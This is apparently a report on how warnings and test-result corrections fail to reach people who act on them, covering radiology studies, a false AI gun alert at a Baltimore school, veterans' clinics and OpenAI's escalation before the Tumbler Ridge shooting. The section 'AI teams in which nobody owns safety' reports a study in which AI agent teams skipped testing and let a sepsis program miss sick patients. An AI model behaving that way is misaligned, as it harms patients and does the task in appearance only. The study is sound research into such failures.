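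Hospitals had this problem long before they used AI. Trainee radiologists often read emergency scans at night, doctors treat patients based on those readings, and a senior radiologist checks the readings later.

Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, studied the two emergency departments of a Toronto teaching hospital over six months in 2011. They asked 40 emergency doctors to log every revised reading they considered clinically significant. The doctors logged 28 revisions among 18,185 images. In 23 of the 28, the trainee had missed something. The revisions came a median of 4.8 hours after the first reading, and in one case 48 hours. By the time the emergency doctor heard about the revision, 19 of the 28 patients had left.

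The doctors reached all the patients by phone. The revision had a major effect on care in 16 cases, for example by leading to surgery or a hospital admission. The doctors thought three patients had suffered additional illness and none had suffered lasting harm, but nobody followed the patients over the long term. The count is also probably too low, because it relied on busy doctors remembering to log cases and the researchers didn't compare the log with the radiology records.

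In *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2022) studied patients whom doctors at a large hospital in Seoul had called back after discharge because the final report differed from the trainee's.

| | Toronto | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Six months in 2011 | 2013 to 2021 |
| Scans | X-ray, CT, ultrasound | CT, MRI |
| What counted | Revisions that emergency doctors logged as significant | Recalls of patients who had already left |
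| Number | 28 of 18,185 (0.15%) | 759 of 171,419 (0.4%) |
| Time to final report | Median 4.8 hours | Over 9 hours in 58% of cases |

The Toronto rate looks much lower mainly because two-thirds of the images there were X-rays, which produced only three of the revisions. For CT scans alone, the Toronto doctors logged 23 revisions among 4,888 scans, or 0.47%. Late corrections are rare in both places, but a busy hospital will still have to make them regularly, as in Seoul, where they came to nearly two a week.

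Son and colleagues had follow-up for 686 of the recalled patients. Of these, 147 needed hospital admission, 40 had late operations, and one went to intensive care. None died in hospital within 30 days. Among patients whose final report took more than nine hours, 24% needed admission, compared with 17% of the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of disease and scan. The delay may have made some patients sicker, but late operations and other serious outcomes were no more common among patients with slower reports, so it's unclear from this study whether it did.

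Hospitals can reduce the problem by producing the final report sooner. The Toronto hospital put senior radiologists on site outside normal hours, and the share of daytime CT scans with a final report within four hours rose from 17% to 76%. Hospitals can also prepare for corrections. Friedman and colleagues advise emergency doctors to check a patient's phone number before discharge, and to warn patients who leave after hours that somebody may call within 24 to 36 hours.

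The same choice comes up when a company runs a quick AI check on new code and a slower, more thorough one afterwards. If the quick check clears the code at noon and the slow one finds a flaw at five, customers may have been using the flawed version all afternoon. The company can hold the release until the slow check finishes, or release at noon and make sure engineers can withdraw the change within minutes. Waiting makes more sense when the action is hard to undo.

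### Withdrawn warnings that people still act on

On October 20, 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, an AI system that searches school camera images for guns, had raised an alert about him. He had been eating a bag of crisps. School safety staff had cancelled the alert before anyone called the police.

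In the Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
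| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Staff sent the cancellation as another text message. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook that message. The principal said they didn't notice the cancellation until after they had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

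The Inspector General found no bias in the software and called for more training. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but investigators couldn't verify this because nobody produced attendance records. The procedure also seems to have been unclear. In The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, published that week, a district spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, then that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. According to the district's timeline, people outside the safety office received alerts only for awareness.

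Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on November 17, 2026. Their claims go further than the Inspector General's findings, and no court has ruled on them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the students allege that the principal took a screenshot of the original alert and sent it to the school's officer, who forwarded it to police. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports their claim that the principal overrode the cancellation, which implies that the principal knew about it. According to the Inspector General, the principal learned of the cancellation only later. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. In a statement to WMAR-2, Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that everyone who received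 the alert was notified of the cancellation.

News reports don't all agree on the order of events either. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* seems to place the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline puts it 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, and the Inspector General's account also puts it first.

If that timeline is right, human reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. But the cancellation reached the principal as a separate message that was easy to miss, and it didn't reach the officers who went to the school. Ten people in the police department had received the alert and, if Omnilert is right, the cancellation. The precinct, however, heard about the alert from the school's officer, outside the system that had recorded the cancellation.

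Warnings often weaken as they pass between AI agents, but this one got stronger. Safety staff had ruled out a possible gun, yet the warning became a report of a person with a weapon.

Cancellations are also routine in Baltimore County. District staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to police. The system therefore has to deliver cancellations at least as reliably as alerts.

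### Why a status code notifies nobody

Most record systems can mark an output as out of date. FHIR, a standard that many hospitals and software companies use to exchange health data, gives every diagnostic report a status. The most relevant ones are:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Preliminary | Some early results are available, but the report isn't final |
| Final | The report is complete, and an authorised person has verified it |
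| Amended | Somebody changed the report after it became final |
| Cancelled | The test never started or never finished |
| Entered in error | Somebody withdrew the report after releasing it |

"Cancelled" has a narrower meaning here than in Baltimore. A false alarm that staff withdraw after sending it out is closer to "entered in error". If one system uses "cancelled" for a test that never took place and another uses it for a warning that proved false, a program that passes records between them can mislead its users.

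Systems can also give each version of a record its own number. Two people on the phone can then check whether they are reading the same version, and a later investigator can see which one a doctor relied on. Without the number, "the final report" could mean the one signed at 10:06 or a correction signed that afternoon.

But updating a report's status and version number in a database does not by itself inform the people who received the earlier result. Suppose that in the invented hospital, the radiologist spots the mistake at 2 p.m. and amends the report. The server stores version 2 and changes the status from "final" to "amended". The emergency doctor read version 1 at 10:20 and has no reason to open the report again, and the woman is at home with a letter saying that her scan was normal, so neither of them knows about the correction.

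FHIR lets one computer system subscribe to changes in another's records, but people have to set this up and decide whom the receiving system should alert. The Baltimore case shows the same gap. Omnilert told CBS News that the event was marked as resolved in its system within moments, and that its involvement ended there. Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?* that the company's notifications can include information about an alert's status. A screenshot, however, shows only the status when it was taken.

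### Sending the correction to everyone who has the old version

A correction has to reach the people who may act on the earlier version, so the system needs a list of who received it. For the invented scan, the notice might read:

> Version 2 replaces the report signed at 10:06. It reports a possible small bleed, whereas the earlier version reported no bleeding. The patient should be called back for a repeat scan today. This report was sent to the emergency doctor and the family doctor, and the emergency doctor needs to reply.

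This is much more useful than a message that the report has been updated, because the reader can see what changed without comparing the two versions. It also makes one person responsible for the next step. The Seoul hospital handles critical discrepancies similarly. The senior radiologist phones a liaison doctor and enters the case in a reporting system, which texts the doctors on call. For minor discrepancies, the radiologist only enters the case. In both cases, someone phones the patient.

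A written procedure doesn't guarantee that the call takes place. In Toronto, senior radiologists were supposed to tell the emergency doctor about significant errors, and to do so by phone if the errors were critical. Friedman and colleagues found that in several of the 28 cases, staff hadn't followed the policy properly and the emergency doctors learned of the errors late.

Forwarded copies are harder to correct because the original system has no record of who has them. One solution is to share a link that always opens the current version, with any cancellation displayed across the image. People will still take screenshots, so anyone about to take drastic action should check the status first. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to verify an alert's status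 before they send officers. It also recommends telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. The organisation represents the students in the case, so it isn't a neutral source, but the dispatch check is sensible whoever wins, since it would work even if everyone earlier in the chain had missed the cancellation.

The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format. With fewer recipients, fewer people would need a correction if an alert were wrong. People who are sent an alert "for awareness" may also act on it, since a principal who sees what looks like an armed student will naturally want to do something.

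A cancellation can be wrong, so a rule against questioning one would be dangerous in a school. A principal who can see a gun should call the police at once. When the only evidence is the picture that safety staff have already reviewed, the principal should raise any doubts with them. The Lawyers' Committee suggests requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. In this case, that would have required a phone call. The principal did try to contact safety staff but evidently didn't get through in time, so someone has to be available to answer.

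### Keeping a report open until someone decides on its flags

Correction notices depend on somebody noticing a mistake, so they don't help when the final output silently omits a flag. The usual proposal is a carry-forward rule, under which the radiologist cannot close the final output until they have included each earlier flagged finding, rejected it with a reason, or passed it to someone else.

The rule wouldn't have saved the 10:09 flag, because there was no flag to decide on when the radiologist signed at 10:06. It needs a second part for late arrivals, so that a flag without a disposition reopens a closed report. With both parts in place, the morning could go like this:

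1. At 10:06, the radiologist signs version 1. The software records that the AI result hasn't arrived.
2. At 10:09, the flag arrives. The software puts the scan back at the top of the worklist and tells the emergency department that a new finding awaits review.
3. At 10:14, the radiologist looks again, confirms the bleed and signs version 2, with the status "amended".
4. At 10:15, the software sends version 2 to the emergency doctor and asks for a reply.
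5. At 10:20, the doctor keeps the woman in hospital.

The hospital could instead hold every report until the AI tool has finished. That is simpler, but it delays results for patients whose scans are plainly normal, and if the tool breaks down, no report can close. The hold therefore needs a time limit, and flags can still arrive after it. Reopening reports when a flag arrives late is probably less disruptive. If the hospital reads 300 scans a day, the AI result might come late for 30 of them. If one in ten of those has a flag, radiologists have to look again at three scans a day.

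Agent teams can use the same rule. Ordinary software can list every finding an agent raises and block any final answer that doesn't address each one. In the brain scan case, the model writing the answer would have had to include a reason for rejecting the enlarged spaces. That reason might still have been that two of the three agents disagreed, which only restates the vote. The software could require a reason that refers to the image, but it couldn't check whether the reason was good.

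Neither Zhu and colleagues nor the two hospital studies tested a carry-forward rule, so its effect on lost flags is unknown. The rule guarantees that every flag gets a recorded answer, but a hurried radiologist can click "rejected" without looking. If the software also has a button that rejects all open flags at once, some reports will still close without anyone considering the flags, though the record will show that a radiologist did.

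## Making sure an accepted flag leads to action

Even after a reviewer accepts a flag, nobody may act on it. Somebody has to order the scan, fix the code or phone the patient, and that person often works elsewhere and is busy with other work. Speeding up detection and review may not help much if the delay comes afterwards.

### Faster reports, but the same wait for a CT scan

LungIMPACT, the English trial of chest X-ray software mentioned earlier, ran at five NHS trusts from July 2023 to December 2024. Woznitza and colleagues published the results in March 2026, based on 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested. The software examined every X-ray, and the radiologists and radiographers who wrote the reports could always see its marks. The only difference was that on randomly chosen days, the software also sent an alert to the worklist for each X-ray it considered abnormal, so that staff could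 report those first.

| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Prioritisation also made no significant difference to how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis. The 53-day figure is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many CT scans that were unrelated to the X-ray.

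English guidance recommends that patients with a suspicious X-ray have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. Hospitals did 88 same-day CT scans with prioritisation and 84 without it, from about 46,000 X-rays in each group.

The result is less surprising given that prioritisation brought the median report forward by about 13 hours, while patients with cancer typically waited more than six weeks for a diagnosis. Even if the full 13 hours had carried through to diagnosis, the wait would have been only about 1% shorter. The saving may have been larger for flagged X-rays, since the median covers all X-rays. But the trial couldn't have detected a 1% change, because its margin of error runs from a 17% shorter wait for diagnosis to a 16% longer one.

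Woznitza and colleagues similarly explain that reports arrived sooner, but not soon enough to change what happened next, and that hospitals had little capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange further tests. In April 2025, the median wait for a chest CT scan in England was 15 days, so a patient whose report was ready half a day early would join the queue for a scan only half a day sooner.

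Some of the same researchers had previously roughly halved the time to diagnosis without AI. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at one London hospital that randomly assigned clinic sessions to immediate or standard reporting. In the immediate sessions, radiographers reported each X-ray before the patient left the department and offered a same-day CT scan to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days with standard reporting.

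Standard reports at that hospital took a median of only one hour, so quicker reporting can hardly explain a 31-day difference. The more likely cause is that the patient was still in the building and the radiographer who had just read the X-ray could request the CT scan. The researchers also think that quick access to CT made the difference. Their trial included only 49 cancers, though, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than 31 days.

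LungIMPACT left such changes out because the researchers wanted to test prioritisation on its own. They now advise hospitals not to add AI prioritisation for X-rays of this kind. As one option, they suggest having a person review each AI-flagged X-ray immediately and, if the finding is real, start a set package of further tests. Similarly, if a company's engineers take six weeks to fix a confirmed flaw, confirming it half a day sooner will make little difference.

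### Cancers the AI marked and the radiologist didn't

LungIMPACT also recorded what happened when the AI and the radiology report disagreed. Woznitza and colleagues grouped the 558 lung cancers by whether each had called the X-ray normal, combining the days with and without prioritisation:

| AI output | Radiology report | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
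| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The difference between 106 and 38 days doesn't show that following the AI would have saved each of the 53 patients 68 days. The trial randomised days to different queue rules, and didn't randomise patients to doctors who followed or ignored the AI. A cancer that a radiologist overlooks is likely to be fainter than one that both the radiologist and the AI notice, and the patient may have milder symptoms, so it could have taken longer to diagnose whatever the report said.

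The last two rows of the table support this. The radiology report was normal in both groups, yet doctors diagnosed cancers 71 days sooner when the AI had marked them. Unless somebody later acted on the AI's marks, the cancers or patients in the two groups must have differed, or the gap was partly chance. Similar differences could account for some of the 68 days.

"Abnormal" also meant any abnormality, so an X-ray counted even if the software marked an enlarged heart and missed the tumour. A doctor who followed the AI in such a case might have investigated only the heart. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which a later review found a definite error by the person who wrote the report. A CT scan in those 106 days might have found the cancer, so some of the 53 patients could probably have been diagnosed earlier, but nobody knows how many.

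Following the AI every time would also create a lot of work. Its output differed from the radiology report on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total. Expert reviewers examined 26,505 of these and found nothing to act on in 21,511, although doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers in that group. The reviewers recommended action on the other 4,994. The paper's summary reports that review identified actionable findings in 6,750 X-rays, but that number includes 1,756 that nobody reviewed.

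### Alerts that doctors read but didn't act on

In LungIMPACT, the main obstacle after a report was a shortage of capacity. Follow-up can also fail because nobody is sure whose job it is. Some of the best evidence comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) clinics, where electronic records show whether a doctor opened an alert.

The American figures cited earlier on unacknowledged and lost results come from an early VA study, *Communication outcomes of critical imaging results*. It looked for lost results only among unacknowledged alerts, on the assumption that a doctor who had read an alert would act on it.

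Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, tested that assumption at a Houston hospital and its five satellite clinics. Over eight months, radiologists sent 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans. The researchers checked each patient's record for a response, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If they found none and the case still seemed to need action, they phoned the doctor.

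Four weeks after the alert, 92 patients had received no follow-up. Doctors had opened the alert in 71 of those cases, so a manager who tracked only unread alerts would have missed most of them. Patients received no follow-up for 7.3% of the alerts that doctors had read and 9.7% of those they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The software made this worse. An alert disappeared from the doctor's screen as soon as the doctor opened it. A doctor who read one between appointments and meant to deal with it later had no reminder. Alerts that nobody opened disappeared after two weeks.

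The clinics also had a safeguard that may have backfired. When a trainee, specialist or stand-in ordered a scan, the system alerted both that person and the patient's regular doctor. The researchers counted an alert as read if either opened it, and as followed up if either acted.

| | One doctor alerted | Two doctors alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 589 | 607 |
| Nobody opened the alert | 12.0% | 24.0% |
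| No follow-up after four weeks | 6.6% | 8.7% |

Singh and colleagues found that the odds of missing follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients as with one, after adjusting for the type of doctor, specialty and scan. The unadjusted difference could be due to chance. Each recipient may have assumed that the other would handle it. Seven of the doctors the team phoned said, without being asked, that somebody else was responsible.

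The clinics didn't assign the second alert at random. Scans ordered by a stand-in or a specialist may be harder to follow up for other reasons, such as the doctor moving to another clinic before the result arrives. The study is good evidence that alerting a second person doesn't reliably prevent losses, but weaker evidence that it causes them.

The delays mattered. Of the 92 patients, 26 later received a new diagnosis, and 11 of those had cancer.

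### AI teams in which nobody owns safety

Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets.

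The researchers used five Anthropic models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the other two models.

An AI reviewer then read the transcripts. In teams, agents were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Each agent tended to stick to its own part of the code. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could also act.

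They tried several remedies on this task and on a second one, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the second.

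| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 | +12 |
| Team with a group chat | +13 | +4 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 | +5 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a specification | +32 | +9 |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, which was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, including other agents' work. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems. This fits the VA finding about two recipients, since a shared duty is easy to leave to someone else.

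Making the manager responsible for safety concerns didn't reliably work either. The manager had no tools for editing files and relied on the programmers to notice and report problems. Giving responsibility to someone who has little power to act and depends on others' reports is probably not much better than giving it to no one.

The case for a safety lead is weaker than the sepsis column suggests. On the news task, the lead alone made no significant difference. In the sepsis task, controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it removed most of the single agent's advantage. But these behaviours were only observed, not assigned, so this can't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. On the news task, the same three behaviours explained little of the gap.

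Catching more sepsis cases raised the safety score, but it also meant treating more patients and spending more. The researchers used the single agent's balance as the standard, though a different budget might justify a different balance. All the models came from one company, but naming a lead takes only a line or two of instructions, so other developers can easily try it.

### Follow-up in veterans' clinics since then

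The VA has worked on missed test results for years, with limited success. In *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024) studied what happened when the VA reorganised primary care into teams. For most of the cancer-related tests they examined, missed follow-up fell only in the short term.

*A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results* (Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of a more direct approach. Eleven VA medical centres received six months of coaching, a menu of proven improvements, and software that searched patient records for abnormal results with no follow-up. The centres started at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare results before and after each start.

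The programme made no detectable difference. On average, the centres followed up 72% of suspicious lung images in time before it began and 69% during the coaching. After adjusting for calendar month and centre, the researchers estimated a change of 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of more than five points. One centre with very poor follow-up of possible bowel cancer improved from 28% to 56%, but an unusually bad result often improves without any intervention.

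So in roughly three cases out of ten, the software found no timely follow-up. This figure isn't comparable to the 7.7% in the Houston study, because Zubkoff and colleagues relied on a computer search and didn't check individual records or phone doctors. In Houston, the records showed no response to 131 alerts, but in 20 of those cases no action was necessary, and in 19 the doctor had acted without recording it.

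The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and each centre chose its own improvements, usually three or four. Ten of the 11 gave patients better access to their results, and six tried to reduce unnecessary notifications. None set aside time for doctors to review results and act on them. The lack of time may not be the main reason the programme failed, but reminders can't help much if doctors have no time to respond to them.

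### The parts of a closed loop

Suppose the radiologist has confirmed the shadow on the X-ray of the 63-year-old man with a cough, described earlier, and advised a CT scan. To close the loop, his hospital could use rules like these, with invented deadlines:

| Finding | Acknowledge within | If nobody does | Act within | Close when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger, such as a brain bleed | 10 minutes | Phone the doctor on call | 1 hour | A doctor has examined the patient |
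| Suspected cancer | 1 working day | Alert a named colleague | 3 days | The CT report is in the record |
| Small nodule that needs a repeat scan | 7 days | Alert a follow-up nurse | 6 months | The repeat scan's report is in the record |

The man's GP owns the task, and only the GP or a named stand-in can accept it. Other people can see the flag, but the system shows them who is dealing with it. Singh and colleagues' first proposal was that every institution should publish a policy on who must act on an abnormal result. The American Medical Association's *Reviewing test results* recommends sending most results only to the ordering clinician. But if a scan was ordered by a stand-in who won't see the patient again, the regular doctor may be the better owner.

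The deadline depends on the harm a delay could cause. For example, VA policy requires the clinician who ordered a test, or a designee, to tell the patient about an abnormal result within 7 days if it requires action and within 14 days if it doesn't (Meyer, Scott and Singh, 2022, *Adherence to National Guidelines for Timeliness of Test Results Communication to Patients*).

If the GP is on holiday, the flag needs to go to someone else. Defense Health Agency (2020) rules for US military hospitals require a record system that lets clinicians name someone to receive results while they are away. A backup should take over only after a deadline passes or the owner hands over the task. Alerting both people from the start would bring back the problem in Houston.

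Valley Medical Center's *Changes to Critical Lab Results Process in Latest Epic Upgrade* (2026) describes a short version of this sequence, which the American hospital introduced in May. The clinician gets a notification of a critical laboratory result. If the clinician doesn't acknowledge it within 10 minutes, laboratory staff phone the clinical team. Nurses can see the notification but can't acknowledge it, so they can't accidentally clear an alert meant for a doctor.

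Repeat alerts should also use a different channel, since a second email to someone who ignores email achieves little. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which researchers looked for patients with overdue follow-up, first emailed their clinicians, then phoned them, and finally told the clinical directors. Patients got their follow-up and diagnoses sooner, although some clinicians still didn't respond.

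### Why acknowledgement isn't enough

As HSIB warned, acknowledging a result doesn't guarantee action. If the hospital closes the flag upon acknowledgment, it removes the reminder while the owner still needs it, as the VA software did.

Acknowledgement is still useful because it comes early. The hospital can't wait three days for a CT report to find out that the GP is away, but it can notice a missing acknowledgement the next morning and alert a colleague. The loop therefore needs two timers, one that stops when the owner accepts the task and another that stops only when somebody has done it.

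Ordering a follow-up doesn't guarantee that it happens. A GP may order a CT scan, but the patient may miss the appointment or the hospital may cancel it. If the flag closes when the GP places the order, nobody will notice that the scan didn't happen. Keeping the flag open until the CT report arrives avoids this. Similarly, a software company could keep a vulnerability open until a test shows that the attack no longer works on the version customers use, rather than closing it when an engineer writes a fix.

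Sometimes the right response is to do nothing, for example because the patient is already being treated or declines the scan. The owner then needs a way to close the flag with a reason that someone else can check, as with an overruled flag. Otherwise, staff will either order pointless tests to clear the list or learn to ignore overdue flags.

### Northwestern's follow-up system

In December 2020, Northwestern Medicine, which runs 11 hospitals around Chicago, introduced an early system with several of these parts. Northwestern's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Solve One of Health Care’s Most Enduring Problems* (2022) describes how it works. The AI reads the radiologist's written report, not the scan, and looks for findings that need follow-up. These are often incidental, such as a lung nodule on an X-ray taken for pneumonia. The doctor who ordered the X-ray may be thinking only about the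 pneumonia.

When the AI finds a recommendation, the system alerts the ordering doctor and lets them order the next scan from the same screen. It also notifies the patient through an online portal. If nobody schedules the follow-up, it sends another alert. Nurses contact patients who have no doctor at Northwestern or don't use the portal.

In about a year, the system screened more than 460,000 imaging studies and flagged 23,000 with recommendations about the lungs, about 68 a day. Northwestern's announcement doesn't report how many of those patients completed their follow-up, or how many would have done so without the system. The numbers show that a hospital group can identify and track findings on this scale, but they don't show whether patients benefited.

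More recent figures have a similar gap. IISE's *Closing the Loop*, a project description from an industrial engineers' institute, covers the VA medical centre in Birmingham, Alabama, where staff updated policies, trained stand-ins and improved how they recorded contact with patients. Compliance with the rules on telling patients their results rose from 76% to 94% by the first quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, and the number of open alerts fell from 578,000 to 158,000. Notification improved a lot, but these figures don't show how many patients had the scan or treatment they needed. The fall in open alerts is also ambiguous, because staff can clear an alert without dealing with it.

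### What current rules require

The Joint Commission accredits many US hospitals. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, include a goal on critical test results. Each hospital must define which results are critical, who reports them to whom, and how quickly. It must also evaluate whether staff report them on time, but the goal doesn't require it to check whether anyone acted on the results.

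In an earlier version of the goal, the Joint Commission (2024) says the purpose is prompt treatment and describes critical results as ones that may indicate a life-threatening situation. The Joint Commission (2025) says its rewrite for 2026 introduced no new concepts. A hospital could meet the goal by phoning through every critical result on time, even if some patients never got treatment.

Each hospital writes its own definition of a critical finding, and a suspected cancer may not meet it. In Houston, radiologists were required to phone only about life-threatening or emergency findings. Of the 92 results without timely follow-up, 62 involved a suspected new cancer. Among patients not admitted to hospital, follow-up was missing for 11.3% when the alert was only electronic and 1.5% when a radiologist also spoke to a clinician. Much of that difference probably reflects how urgent the cases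 were, but Singh and colleagues suggest that hospitals reconsider which findings warrant a phone call.

Other bodies address who is responsible for a finding and whether follow-up is completed. The Washington Medical Commission's guidance for the state's clinicians, *Communicating Diagnostic Test Results and Time Critical Information to Patients and Practitioners* (2025), says that communication about results should identify who is responsible for telling the patient. According to Health Imaging's *Managing incidental radiologic findings*, an expert panel in an initiative led by the American College of Radiology proposed nine quality measures for incidental findings. One covers closing the loop once the patient has completed the recommended follow-up. That measure comes closer to proof of action, but all nine are guidance that hospitals can choose not to use.

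### The cost in staff time and interruptions

Checking only overdue flags can take little work. In the Houston study, the researchers made 111 phone calls to doctors over eight months, or about three a week. They found 92 patients who still needed follow-up, and within about a week doctors had taken the appropriate action for half of them. Finding out whom to call took more work, because a reviewer had to go through the records for all 1,196 alerts. Software can do much of that search, though it will also list some patients whose doctors acted without recording it.

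The staff time needed rises quickly in a larger system. If a nurse spent 10 minutes on each of Northwestern's 68 daily findings, the work would take more than 11 hours a day. If the software could confirm 70% of the follow-ups from the records, nurses would need about three and a half hours a day for the rest.

The burden of interruptions is harder to measure. Singh and colleagues note that doctors often receive several hundred normal results a week as well as many abnormal alerts. Every reminder takes attention away from these, even one about a scan that has already taken place. They therefore recommend withdrawing an alert if the patient dies, or if the patient is admitted to hospital or the radiologist phones before anyone has read the alert. But a phone call or an admission doesn't prove that anyone acted on the finding, so a safer system would stop the reminder and keep the flag open.

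Hospitals can also save the most disruptive methods for the cases that need them. A phone call within minutes makes sense for a brain bleed. For a small nodule due for another scan in six months, the system can alert a nurse only if the date passes without a scan.

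## How AI companies escalate flags about users and agents

After an AI company confirms that a user has been writing about violence, its staff still have to decide what to do, and their options range from closing the case to sending police to someone's home. A correct flag can therefore pass every earlier stage and still not reach outsiders because it doesn't meet the company's own rule for telling them. In radiology, by contrast, everyone agrees that a patient needs a scan once a radiologist confirms a suspected cancer, and the hard part is making sure the scan happens.

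The best-documented example is OpenAI's handling of an account whose owner later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### From an automated flag to a police report

In April 2026, OpenAI described how it handles signs of violence in ChatGPT conversations. In outline:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff review it together with the user's earlier behaviour.
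2. If staff find a serious enough violation, OpenAI bans the account and any others it can link to the same person. The user can appeal.
3. If the case suggests serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria.
4. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI says only a limited subset of cases gets closer investigation, and most enforcement involves only the company and the user. It lists both classifiers and reasoning models as detection tools but doesn't say whether the reasoning models recheck what the classifiers flag.

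The April account gives no figures for recall, review times or the number of conversations that staff read. OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The figure covers only flags that reached the end of the pipeline. Outsiders can't estimate how many correct flags OpenAI lost without knowing how many cases investigators turned down and what those users did later.

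OpenAI publishes more about other kinds of reports. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. It also lists 28 emergency requests for user data, but governments initiated those.

Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT teen safety* that a Community Safety Report on violence prevention is due in early 2027. It will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to particular statistics, so the report might leave out the cases OpenAI declined to refer.

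### The flag before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flags the account. Staff review it, and the company bans it without telling police |
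| Some time after the ban | The user opens a second account, which OpenAI doesn't connect with the first |
| February 10, 2026 | The shooting |
| Days after the shooting | OpenAI contacts Canadian police, and finds the second account once the shooter's name is public |
| February 20 | OpenAI confirms that it had considered a referral in June |
| February 26 | OpenAI tells Canadian ministers that it would now refer the June account |
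| April 23 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologises to the town |

Nobody disputes the main sequence of events. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to the ministers that the automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered both a ban and a referral. The reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. Of the seven steps described at the start, detection, recording, routing and reading all worked, but the flag went no further than the decision step.

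The reviewers confirmed the software's finding that the account broke the rules on violence, and the company acted on it. The company rejected only the further conclusion that police needed to know. A company that counted flags by how they were resolved would probably have recorded this one as confirmed and closed, and treated it as a success.

### Who overruled whom

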